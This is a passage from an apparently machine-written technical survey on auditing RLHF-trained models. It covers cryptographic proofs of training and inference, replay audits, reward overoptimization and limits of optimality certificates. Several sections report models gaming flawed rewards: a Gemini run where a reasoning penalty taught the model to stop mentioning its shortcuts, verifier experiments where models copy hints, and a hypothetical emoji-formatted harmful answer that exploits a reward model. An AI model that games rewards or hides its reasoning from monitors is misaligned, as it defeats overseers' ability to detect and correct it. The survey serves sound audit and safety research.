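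The cost is also a learned score, so a constraint can limit only the harm that the cost model detects. In the example, the cap on C raises the probability of B from 47% to 62%. If B is also harmful and the cost model misses it, the constraint has made that harm more common, even though the certificate is still valid. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the safety scores cause only small violations of the constraint, but they measure those errors on the reference model's responses. An auditor should also have people rate responses from the fine-tuned model, particularly the kinds that became more common after training.

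## Tying the certificate to the real weights and the real training run

Every check so far has started from files the company supplied: weights, a dataset, and a formula with its penalties and caps. A company could submit one model for the audit and deploy another, or certify a policy against a reward model it never used in training. The certificate would be valid but would provide no evidence about the model users actually use.

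### Commitments

A cryptographic *commitment* is a short string that the company computes from a file and publishes. The company can later "open" it by revealing the file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says that a commitment must be *binding*, so that the company cannot open it to a different file, and *hiding*, so that the string reveals nothing about the file.

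The simplest version uses a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint (32 bytes for the common SHA-256) that changes completely if a single weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash is binding. But it hides a file poorly when the file has few possible contents. If a company hashed only its value of $\beta$, anyone could hash 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

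For a dataset, the company can use a *Merkle tree*. The company hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the company to the whole dataset. To prove that one comparison belongs to a dataset of 30,000 without revealing the others, the company gives the auditor that comparison and 15 hashes, from which the auditor recomputes the root.

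A certificate for a fine-tuned policy needs commitments to the final weights, the reference policy, the reward model, the prompts, $\beta$ and any caps. Leaving one out lets the company cheat, for example by naming a recent copy of the model as the reference policy.

The company should commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data. If the company sees the data first, it can train on them and get a good score that is little evidence of how the model performs on other data. The choice must also be hard to predict, because a company can prepare for a well-known benchmark before the auditor picks it. After revealing a test, the auditor needs a new one for the next version of the model.

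A commitment does not prove which model answers users' questions. Balan and colleagues point out that customers who use a model over the internet cannot tell whether they are getting the one they paid for or one that is cheaper to run. A zero-knowledge *proof of inference* can show that a given response came from the committed weights. If the audit and the proof of inference refer to the same commitment, they concern the same weights.

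Proving every response would take far too much computation, but the auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If 5% of responses came from a different model, checking 60 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the company committed to its responses before learning which ones the auditor would pick. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked such proofs from the raw data through to the final response.

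### Proving every training step

Commitments fix which files the auditor is talking about. A process proof shows that the declared training turned one committed file into another. Garg and colleagues' proof for logistic regression was an early example. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to deep networks with a system called Kaizen.

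After each training step, Kaizen produces a commitment to the new weights and a proof that the whole run so far was correct. Each proof incorporates the one before it, so the proof doesn't grow with the number of steps. It is 1.36 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about a tenth of a second.

Producing the proof is much slower. For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, each training step on a batch of 16 examples took 22 minutes to prove. At that rate, one pass over 30,000 examples, or 1,875 steps, would take about 29 days to prove. Language models usually have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters.

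Fine-tuning with LoRA changes far fewer numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof system that takes advantage of this. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and a *manifest*, which lists details such as the optimizer settings, the adapter's rank and the rules for choosing data. The proof then shows that every step followed the manifest. When the researchers changed the learning rate or another optimizer setting partway through training, the proof failed.

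The manifest can also limit what goes into training. In one test, medical examples could make up at most 5% of each pass over the data, and the auditor confirmed this without seeing the examples. A similar rule could cap how many preference comparisons came from an AI judge.

Proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Ten thousand steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours if proved one after another. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The proof uses approximate arithmetic, which made the trained models' perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 2–3% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

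These experiments trained models to imitate example answers. Akgül and colleagues suggest replacing the imitation loss with a preference loss such as DPO's, but report no results for it. Proving an RLHF run would be harder still, because the proof would have to cover how the policy generated its responses and how the reward model scored them.

Neither system prevents the seed-picking attack from the convex case. Publishing the seed with the manifest doesn't help if the company has already tried many seeds in private and picked the one it likes. The auditor would have to contribute to the seed after the company had committed to everything else.

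### Repeating the run and finding the disputed step

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights can avoid most of this cryptography by repeating the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to settle a dispute when the auditor's result differs from the original. Both sides save hashes of the weights at regular intervals and arrange them in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they search the tree for the first point of disagreement, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved points. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the last matching hash and the next one.

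Honest runs of the same training also differ, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over thousands of steps. Earlier schemes allowed for this by tolerating small differences between saved weights, which also made it possible to forge the evidence.

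Srivastava and colleagues instead make the two runs match exactly. The trainer and the auditor both calculate at higher precision than the model needs, then round the result of each layer. When a value is so close to halfway between two rounded numbers that different processors might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This made runs on three types of graphics processor identical for ResNet-50, an image network, and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

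The method increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. The rounding records for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass over a small collection of Shakespeare's works. The guarantee holds if at least one of the auditors who repeat the run is honest. But repeating the run takes at least as much work as the original training, so the method does not make the training auditable under the definition in the background section.

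### Replaying 1% of the steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work by replaying a random sample of steps, usually 1%. (Its "witnesses" are records of a training run, not better solutions.) A program running alongside training writes a signed record of each step. The record contains fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer's internal state, taken before and after the update. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, so the company can't swap in other weights between steps unnoticed. For the sampled steps, the program recomputes the update and checks that it follows the declared procedure.

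Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the fingerprint covers a small set of random combinations of them. Changing only a few weights almost always changes these combinations, but a dishonest trainer could keep them the same by changing many weights in a coordinated way. Liu and Sharma tried such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint still exposed every change that meaningfully altered the model's output.

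The more false updates a run contains, the more likely an audit is to catch at least one. If the auditor replays 1% of steps, that chance is 1% with a single false update, 63% with 100, and 99% with 460. An audit would almost certainly detect the wrong objective if it were used throughout a run of several thousand steps, but might miss a hidden trigger planted in a few steps.

The system is also fast enough for real training. Liu and Sharma used it while pretraining language models with up to 2 billion parameters. In runs split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A CPU can check the finished record piece by piece without loading all of it.

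This speed depends on the strong assumption that the trainer cannot forge the checking program's behaviour. The replays happen on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma have scrambled the program to make it hard to read or alter. Someone who broke the scrambling could sign a false record, and a verifier would accept it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Kaizen's, although the models are up to 200 times larger. A cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly would remove this weakness but would be slower.

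A record of this kind can also show that particular examples were *not* used in training. This helps with the safety test on reserved prompts in the previous section, which is valid only if the company kept those prompts out of training. But a fine-tuning record begins with the starting model, so it cannot rule out a problem that model already had.

### Proving the score of the finished weights

An outcome proof ignores the training run, so its cost does not depend on how long training took. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe one for language models:

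1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and the range of scores that will count as a pass.
2. The company commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof of the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the agreed range.

The weights stay private. A company that claimed a score the committed weights do not attain would have a negligible chance of passing.

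Liang and colleagues report that, for a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the company has to do this only once per model.

The paper estimates the time for a complete proof by adding up separate timings of the main operations, run on made-up numbers in tables of the right size. For larger models, it estimates some of these times from trends. It does not time a complete proof for a real model, which could take longer because the totals cover only these operations.

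Akgül and colleagues' times also look surprisingly low next to these figures. A training step in their standard setup processes 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and its proof must cover running the model and computing the update. Liang and colleagues need more than twice as long just to prove that a model ran on one text of 512 tokens. The two groups used different hardware and methods, but the results are hard to reconcile unless Akgül and colleagues used a far smaller language model.

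The proof applies to a *quantized* copy of the model, in which every weight is rounded to an integer multiple of a fixed unit. If users get a version in another number format, the auditor needs evidence that the two versions score almost the same. Liang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a specialist subject typically changes the loss by about 0.3, far more than their rounding error. But optimality certificates can concern gaps of 0.01 or less, where an auditor would need a proven limit on the rounding error.

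Proving the training loss of a reward model this way on a dataset of 30,000 comparisons would take one graphics processor about 35 days, because the dataset contains 60,000 responses and each takes 50 seconds. A random sample of 200 comparisons would take less than six hours. If the losses had a standard deviation of 0.5, the sample average would typically be within 0.07 of the true average. That is accurate enough to expose a badly trained model but not to certify a gap of 0.01. The auditor also sees the test texts, so a company that wants to keep its preference data secret cannot use that data in the test.

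Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only the score that the model attains. To show how close that score is to the best possible, the auditor also needs a dual bound for the same committed data and class of models. For a linear reward head, Tan and colleagues' proof of closeness to the optimum already combines the score and the bound. For a deep reward model, the auditor can usually only train challenger models and check whether any of them beats the proved score.

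For a fine-tuned policy, the score is harder to prove because the average reward depends on the responses the policy generates. Liang and colleagues' method evaluates texts that the auditor supplies. It can prove how likely the policy is to produce a given response, but proving the average reward would also require a proof that the responses were sampled correctly.

| Method | What it shows | Largest model tested | Cost | Main assumption |
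|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | every step followed the declared training | 10 million parameters (images) | 22 minutes per step | secure cryptography |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | every LoRA step followed the manifest | not comparable | 17–31 seconds per step | secure cryptography, approximate arithmetic |
| Optimistic training | a repeated run gives identical weights | 117 million | the whole run again, 1.3–1.7 times slower | one honest auditor with full access |
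| Training Witnesses | a random 1% of steps were correct | 2 billion | training at most 1.19 times slower | nobody can forge the checking program |
| zkLLMPoT | the weights attain a stated score | 13 billion (estimated from parts) | 41–131 seconds per 512 tokens | secure cryptography, quantized weights |

### A penalty in the wrong place

A mistake in a training run at Google shows how differently these kinds of evidence work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

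Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

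So the objective Google's engineers intended differed from the one the computer optimized. A process proof would seem the natural way to detect this. If the manifest had limited the penalty to answers, a proof that the run followed the manifest would have failed.

But the engineers did not know about the mistake, so they would probably have produced the manifest from the same faulty code, and the proof would have confirmed that the computer ran this code correctly. Replaying training steps would also have missed the mistake, because Liu and Sharma's program compares each update with the procedure that the company submitted.

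In reinforcement learning, the rewards are often calculated before the update and then passed to it as data. If the error happened in that earlier calculation, every update would replay correctly using the wrong rewards. To find the error, the auditor would need to write a separate program from the plain description of the objective and recompute the rewards for some of the committed batches. One batch in which the model openly mentioned a shortcut could be enough to reveal the difference. This check would take little computation, but it works only if the company has to record the rewards and describe the objective in words as well as code.

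A proof of the attained score would probably have revealed nothing. If the declared reward depends only on the answer, a model gets the same score whether or not it discloses that it took a shortcut.

An optimality certificate should be more sensitive, because a policy trained on one objective will not usually be optimal for another. To estimate how sensitive, we suppose that the run used the KL-penalized objective, with the initial model as the reference policy, and that all responses that take a shortcut have the same declared reward. Among those responses, the optimal policy would keep the original proportion of silent ones, 11.2%. Raising it to 36.4% multiplies the odds of silence by 4.5, which corresponds to a hidden reward for silence of $\beta\log 4.5$, or about $1.5\beta$.

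This change adds at most $0.22\beta$ to the optimality gap, even if every response takes a shortcut. With $\beta=0.01$, that is about 0.002, so an auditor who accepted gaps of up to 0.01 could easily pass the model. The overall gap is small because, under a weak KL penalty, changing how the policy words its reasoning lowers the objective only slightly.

Comparing pairs of responses is a better test. Two responses with the same answer, one of which admits the shortcut, should have equal adjusted rewards under the declared objective. Here they would differ by about $1.5\beta$ on average, which the auditor could check directly. The comparison needs only the probability of each response under the final model and the reference policy. Liang and colleagues' method could in principle prove these probabilities without revealing the weights, though nobody appears to have tried this. The four proofs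 would take about three to four minutes for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and nine minutes for one with 13 billion, if the responses were no longer than 512 tokens. Written reasoning is often much longer.

The pair test also requires the auditor to suspect that the reasoning affected the reward. Recomputing the rewards doesn't require that suspicion, because it can expose any difference between the description and the code, as long as the difference affects the sampled batches. For an honest mistake like this one, a second implementation of the reward would probably have been more useful than any of the cryptographic proofs. If the company might falsify its records, the auditor would need both the second implementation and the proofs.

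## When the certificate is valid and the behaviour is wrong

A model can behave badly even when the company's code matches its description of the objective, users get the certified weights, and the checker accepts the certificate. This can happen because the model maximizes a learned score that only approximates what people want. This is the main objection to treating optimality as evidence of alignment, and both theorems and experiments support it.

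### Accurate on average, wrong on one response

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They compare the learned reward $\hat r$ with a true reward $r$, which nobody can observe directly. The reward model's *error* is its average distance from the truth under $\mu$, the distribution of prompts and responses in its training data. A policy's *regret* measures how far its average true reward, $J(\pi)$, falls short of the best possible:

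$$\text{error}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\left[\frac{|\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)|}{\max r-\min r}\right],\qquad \text{regret}(\pi)=\frac{\max J-J(\pi)}{\max J-\min J}$$

The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. A data distribution is *safe*, for a given error tolerance and regret limit, if no reward model within the tolerance has an optimal policy whose regret exceeds the limit. This definition already assumes that the policy is optimal for the learned reward, which is what a certificate for the policy would prove. It also assumes that the learned reward is close to the true reward, which a certificate for the training loss cannot show.

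A small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, provided that every response has some probability in the data. Suppose a single prompt has responses with true rewards between 0 and 1, with both extremes occurring. The optimal policy picks the response with the highest learned score. If that is not the truly best response, the errors on these two responses add up to at least the regret. So if every response has a probability of at least $p$, the average error is at least $p$ times the regret. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 therefore requires an average error below $0.1p$. With about $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, $p$ is at most $10^{-500}$, so the average error would have to be below $10^{-501}$, which no reward model will ever achieve.

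The worst case is also easy to construct. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that should refuse a dangerous request but could give a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose one in a million responses in the data is this answer and the rest are refusals. The reward model correctly scores every refusal 1, but scores the emoji answer 1.1 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.0000011, yet the optimal policy gives the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 1.

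Adding more examples of the emoji style would fix only that style. If there are 1,000 different harmful styles, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. A reward model with an average error just above 0.001 could overrate that style, so no dataset is safe at this tolerance. Fluri and colleagues prove this for any problem with enough very bad policies that share no responses.

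### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and the same one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a score of 1.1 would make the optimal policy give the emoji answer only about three times in a million. To make up 99% of the optimal policy's responses, the answer would need a score of 2.84. This larger mistake still adds only 0.0000028 to the average error.

Rarer responses are more dangerous because the score they need rises only with the logarithm of their rarity, while their effect on the average error shrinks in proportion to it. An answer with a probability of one in a billion would need a score of 3.53, which adds only 0.0000000035 to the error. Fluri and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for RLHF. Data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response to which the policy gives a low enough probability. They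 expect real language models to meet this condition, since these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of all responses.

The mistake barely affects the preference loss either. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, judges would prefer the emoji answer to a refusal 27% of the time, while the reward model predicts 86%. Only about two in a million comparisons would include the answer, so the error raises the expected loss by about 0.000002. A certificate with an optimality gap of 0.01 would allow thousands of such mistakes. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons would probably not contain the answer.

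Limiting the learned scores gives more protection. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.1$ that is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response could reach at most 2.2%. For $\beta=0.01$ the factor is about $10^{43}$, so limiting the scores gives no protection.

These theorems describe the worst case. Data count as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits them, even if ordinary training would never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many real failures their results explain. They also derive an exact test of whether data are safe for problems without a KL penalty, but applying it requires knowing the true reward.

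### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts knew of a related problem before RLHF existed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. This is because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high.

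The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 such options the average disappointment is about 2.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment but do not remove it. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best of the three 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a consultant spotted an error.

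A certificate of optimality proves only that no other policy has a much higher *estimated* value, so it does not protect against the optimizer's curse. An auditor should therefore not treat the certified value as a forecast of how good people will find the model. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the best solution for an objective estimated from data performs worse, on average, than the estimate suggests. This effect also contributes to the generalization gap of reward models.

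Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards a typical value and moves uncertain estimates furthest. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A response with a score of 3 and a standard error of 3 has an expected true value of 0.3. A response with a score of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 is the better choice, because its expected true value is 1.6. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on what the decision maker wants to get right.

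On its own, the curse causes disappointment more than harm. If the errors are independent and equally large, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and searching more widely doesn't make the choice worse. More optimization reduces the true reward only when the errors are of a different kind, such as large overestimates of unusual responses.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

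Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard early experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

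The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$\text{gain}=d\,(a-bd),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the original policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. According to this formula, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is gone at $d=a/b$, when the KL divergence is four times as large. They chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same effect in DPO and similar methods.

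Gao and colleagues used a learned model as the ground truth. Three studies from 2026 instead use tasks where a program can compute the right answer.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The *verifier*, the program that gave the rewards, checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and errors in the earlier digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward.

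*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) used arithmetic problems and a model of the same size. Each prompt mentioned a classmate's answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half the reward came from a learned estimate of correctness, and half from agreeing with the classmate.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues used rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing facts about the request, such as the user's role. Their program could compute exactly which facts mattered. One of the flawed verifiers they tested gave a high score whenever the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, even if the model also cited irrelevant ones.

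| Study | Flaw in the reward | Reward after training (maximum 1) | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | ignores all but the last two digits | 0.994 | 2.2% correct |
| Wang | pays for agreeing with the classmate | 0.959 | 31.8% correct, after a peak of 81.8% |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | ignores irrelevant citations | 0.940 | quality of 0.667, down from 0.731 |

All three models are close to optimal for the reward they were trained on. No policy can earn more than 1, so 1 is a valid dual bound, and ignoring any KL penalty, the optimality gaps are at most 0.006, 0.041 and 0.06. An auditor could therefore certify all three as near-optimal without any computation, even though one of them gets 98% of its answers wrong.

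Moya and colleagues also prove that if the verifier accepts a response, the training record looks the same whether the response is right or wrong, even if the record contains every prompt, response, reward and gradient. An optimality certificate computed from the record would therefore look the same too. Outside information about correctness helped. When they checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct training, 95.2% of the model's answers were right.

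Wang likewise prevented the failure by checking 5% of responses and giving each check 20 times the weight, so that the checked responses also represented the unchecked ones. The methods that did this kept final accuracy between 96.5% and 98.2%. Replacing the flawed reward with the true result on the checked responses, without the extra weight, left accuracy at 32%, because copying was still rewarded on the other 95%.

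Some flaws in a reward are harmless. Arunkumar and colleagues trained some models with a verifier that was missing one of the access rules. In two runs, the true quality of the models' explanations reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact reward (0.838 and 0.905). The missing rule changed many scores but rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher. A certificate of optimality for this reward would look just like one for the reward that ignored irrelevant citations.

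The size of these effects is uncertain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the irrelevant-citation experiment on different software and hardware, quality fell in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. Moya and colleagues planted their shortcuts deliberately, as did Wang, and all three studies used small models. The experiments show that a near-optimal model can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with commercial models.

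### Equally good reward models that disagree

The preference data may also fit several quite different reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for the initial training on text with five for the training on preferences. The models were almost equally accurate on test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

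The reward models agreed much less about which response was best. When two models with different initial seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chatbot task. In the summary task, fine-tuning a policy with one of the two models made them disagree even more about the policy's responses. A certificate for one model's training loss would not show that the other 24 would have led to different policies.

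Combining several reward models made the results more robust, especially when their initial seeds differed, but it could not correct mistakes they all shared. Summaries became too short when models were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for general quality.

More data would not always settle the matter, because different rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which rewards do. In the simplest case, adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant is different for each prompt. This doesn't change the best policy, because a policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

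Reward models that fit the training data equally well can rank new responses differently. Suppose a linear reward model has one feature for correctness and one for a confident tone, and in every comparison the chosen response was both correct and confident while the rejected one was neither. Only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. If the best sum is 2, then correctness and confidence weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 fit equally well. On a new prompt, the first pair scores a hesitant correct answer 2 points above a confident wrong one, the second scores it 2 points below, and the third scores them equally.

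With an L2 penalty, the optimum is unique and has equal weights. The gradient bound from the convex case would then prove that the submitted weights are close to this optimum. But the equal weights come from the penalty, and nothing in the data supports them over the alternatives.

### Does a small gap identify the fault?

The best reply to all this is that a small gap still helps to locate a fault, by pointing to the objective, the data or the way the model generalizes. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on planning in organizations, has a simple inequality that makes this precise:

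$$\text{true shortfall}\;\le\;2\varepsilon+\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from the best estimated value, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any estimate. If a model falls 0.5 short of the best attainable true value and a certificate shows that $\delta$ is at most 0.01, then the learned reward is wrong by at least 0.245 for some policy. Without a certificate the developer can't draw this conclusion, because the fact that training has stopped doesn't show how large $\delta$ is.

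The certificate adds less when the auditor already has a better policy. Suppose people clearly prefer policy B to the audited policy A. The auditor can compute both policies' values under the learned objective. If A has the higher value, the objective is wrong, and if B does, training missed a better policy. Neither conclusion requires a dual bound. A certificate helps when nobody has found a B, because it bounds how much any undiscovered policy could improve the score. A developer could no longer blame a low score on too little training.

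Even then, the inference can fail for several reasons. One is that the gap is an average over prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model with an average gap of 0.01 could still earn 0 on 1% of prompts where it could have earned 1. A failure that affects one prompt in a thousand might therefore be due to poor optimization despite the small gap. The auditor should estimate the gap separately for the prompts on which the model failed.

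Ties in reward also cause problems. Moya and colleagues' verifier gives a copied hint and a correct answer the same reward, so a model that always copies and one that is always correct are both optimal. The reward made copying possible, but the course of training determined which behaviour the model learned. A KL penalty favours the reference policy's ratio of copied to correct answers, but only weakly, as with the silent shortcuts in Google's training run. Shifting from an even split to almost all copying adds only about $0.59\beta$ to the optimality gap, so a small gap doesn't completely rule out the training process as a cause of the copying.

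The certificate also covers only the prompts it was computed on. A model may be nearly optimal on the training prompts and behave quite differently on others. If it fails on a new kind of request, the auditor can't tell from the certificate whether the reward model would have scored the failure highly or the policy generalized badly. A quick first check is to score the bad response with the reward model. If the score is high, the reward model is at least part of the cause.

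Tests of the reward can mislead too. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which a response must meet two conditions, such as having a correct answer and using the required format, and a separate verifier checks each one. A common test of a verifier is how often it scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. A perfect format verifier gives every well-formatted response the same score, so a success ties with any failure that has the right format but a wrong answer.

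On a set of school mathematics problems, 16% of the untrained model's failures had the right format, so a perfect format verifier would pass this test 92% of the time. After training, 96% of the failures had the right format, and the same verifier would pass only 52% of the time, little better than chance. The model's success rate had more than doubled, but a developer who trusted the test would conclude that the verifier had stopped working.

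Acting on that conclusion can do harm. In another task, models designed heart-signal processors that had to stay within limits on time and memory. A verifier that checked these limits had a perfect score of 1.00 on the original designs. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on newer designs, using labels for overall success, its score fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 for neural networks and to little better than chance for another type of model. Using the retrained verifiers to select designs led to more violations of the limits. The score stayed at 1.00 when they retrained with labels for the limits themselves and included some of the original designs.

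### Would certification encourage over-optimization?

A certificate could also make behaviour worse if developers trained harder to obtain one. Nobody appears to have studied how developers respond to optimality audits, so the evidence is indirect.

Suppose the true gain follows Gao and colleagues' formula with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. It peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, falls to 0.75 at 9 and reaches zero at 16. A careful developer might stop at 4, although the optimum of the stated objective lies at 16. An auditor who insisted on a small optimality gap would be asking the developer to give up the entire gain.

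The developer can avoid this by making the restraint part of the objective. A larger $\beta$ moves the optimum to a KL divergence of about 4, and the developer can then certify the model without further drift. Gao and colleagues found in their reinforcement learning experiments that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Replacing early stopping with an explicit penalty would therefore have changed the gold score little, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

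How much restraint is right depends partly on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain over the reference policy:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and $p$ the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. With 30,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the logarithm is 6.4, so increasing the policy's KL divergence beyond 6.4 cannot raise the limit above 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2.

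The derivation assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gain, although $\log M$ fitted equally well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested an approximation of the Gibbs policy, computed from 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. That kind of policy would qualify for a certificate, so exact optimization need not be harmful if the objective already includes enough restraint. But $p$ is a theoretical quantity that developers cannot look up, so the formula does not directly give them a value for $\beta$.

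Strengthening the KL penalty also cannot repair a bad reward. In Wang's arithmetic experiment, a penalty ten times as strong kept the final accuracy at 79.8% instead of 31.8%, but accuracy was still falling from its peak of 84.7%, and the model had begun to copy the classmate more often.

A fixed limit on the gap also tempts a company to choose a large $\beta$, because it could then meet even a strict limit while barely training the model. In the toy case with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the untrained reference policy is 0.12 below the optimum for $\beta=1$ but only 0.0125 below for $\beta=10$, where the penalty for almost any change outweighs the gain in reward.

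Searching for a certificate can be useful even if the company never gets one. To show that no policy scores much higher, the company has to look for rare responses with very high rewards, including exploits like the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example. It can improve the objective by using these discoveries to correct the reward model, but training the policy on them to close the gap teaches the policy to exploit its reward.

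## Auditing the objective and the model's conduct directly

An optimality certificate does not show whether the model behaves as intended. To find out, an auditor can study which outputs a reward model scores highly, infer a fine-tuned model's objective from its behaviour, search for hidden faults, or prove that the model has a particular property.

### The best and worst one-word answers

The emoji answer in the previous section was dangerous because its score was wrong and it was too rare for anyone to notice. If answers are short enough, an auditor can score every possible one.

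In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, which came to about 128,000 or 256,000 replies depending on the model. The full list of scores proves which single-token reply scores highest, so it is an optimality certificate for a tiny set of responses. An auditor could also compute the exact value of the sum $Z$, from the section on fine-tuned policies, for the same set.

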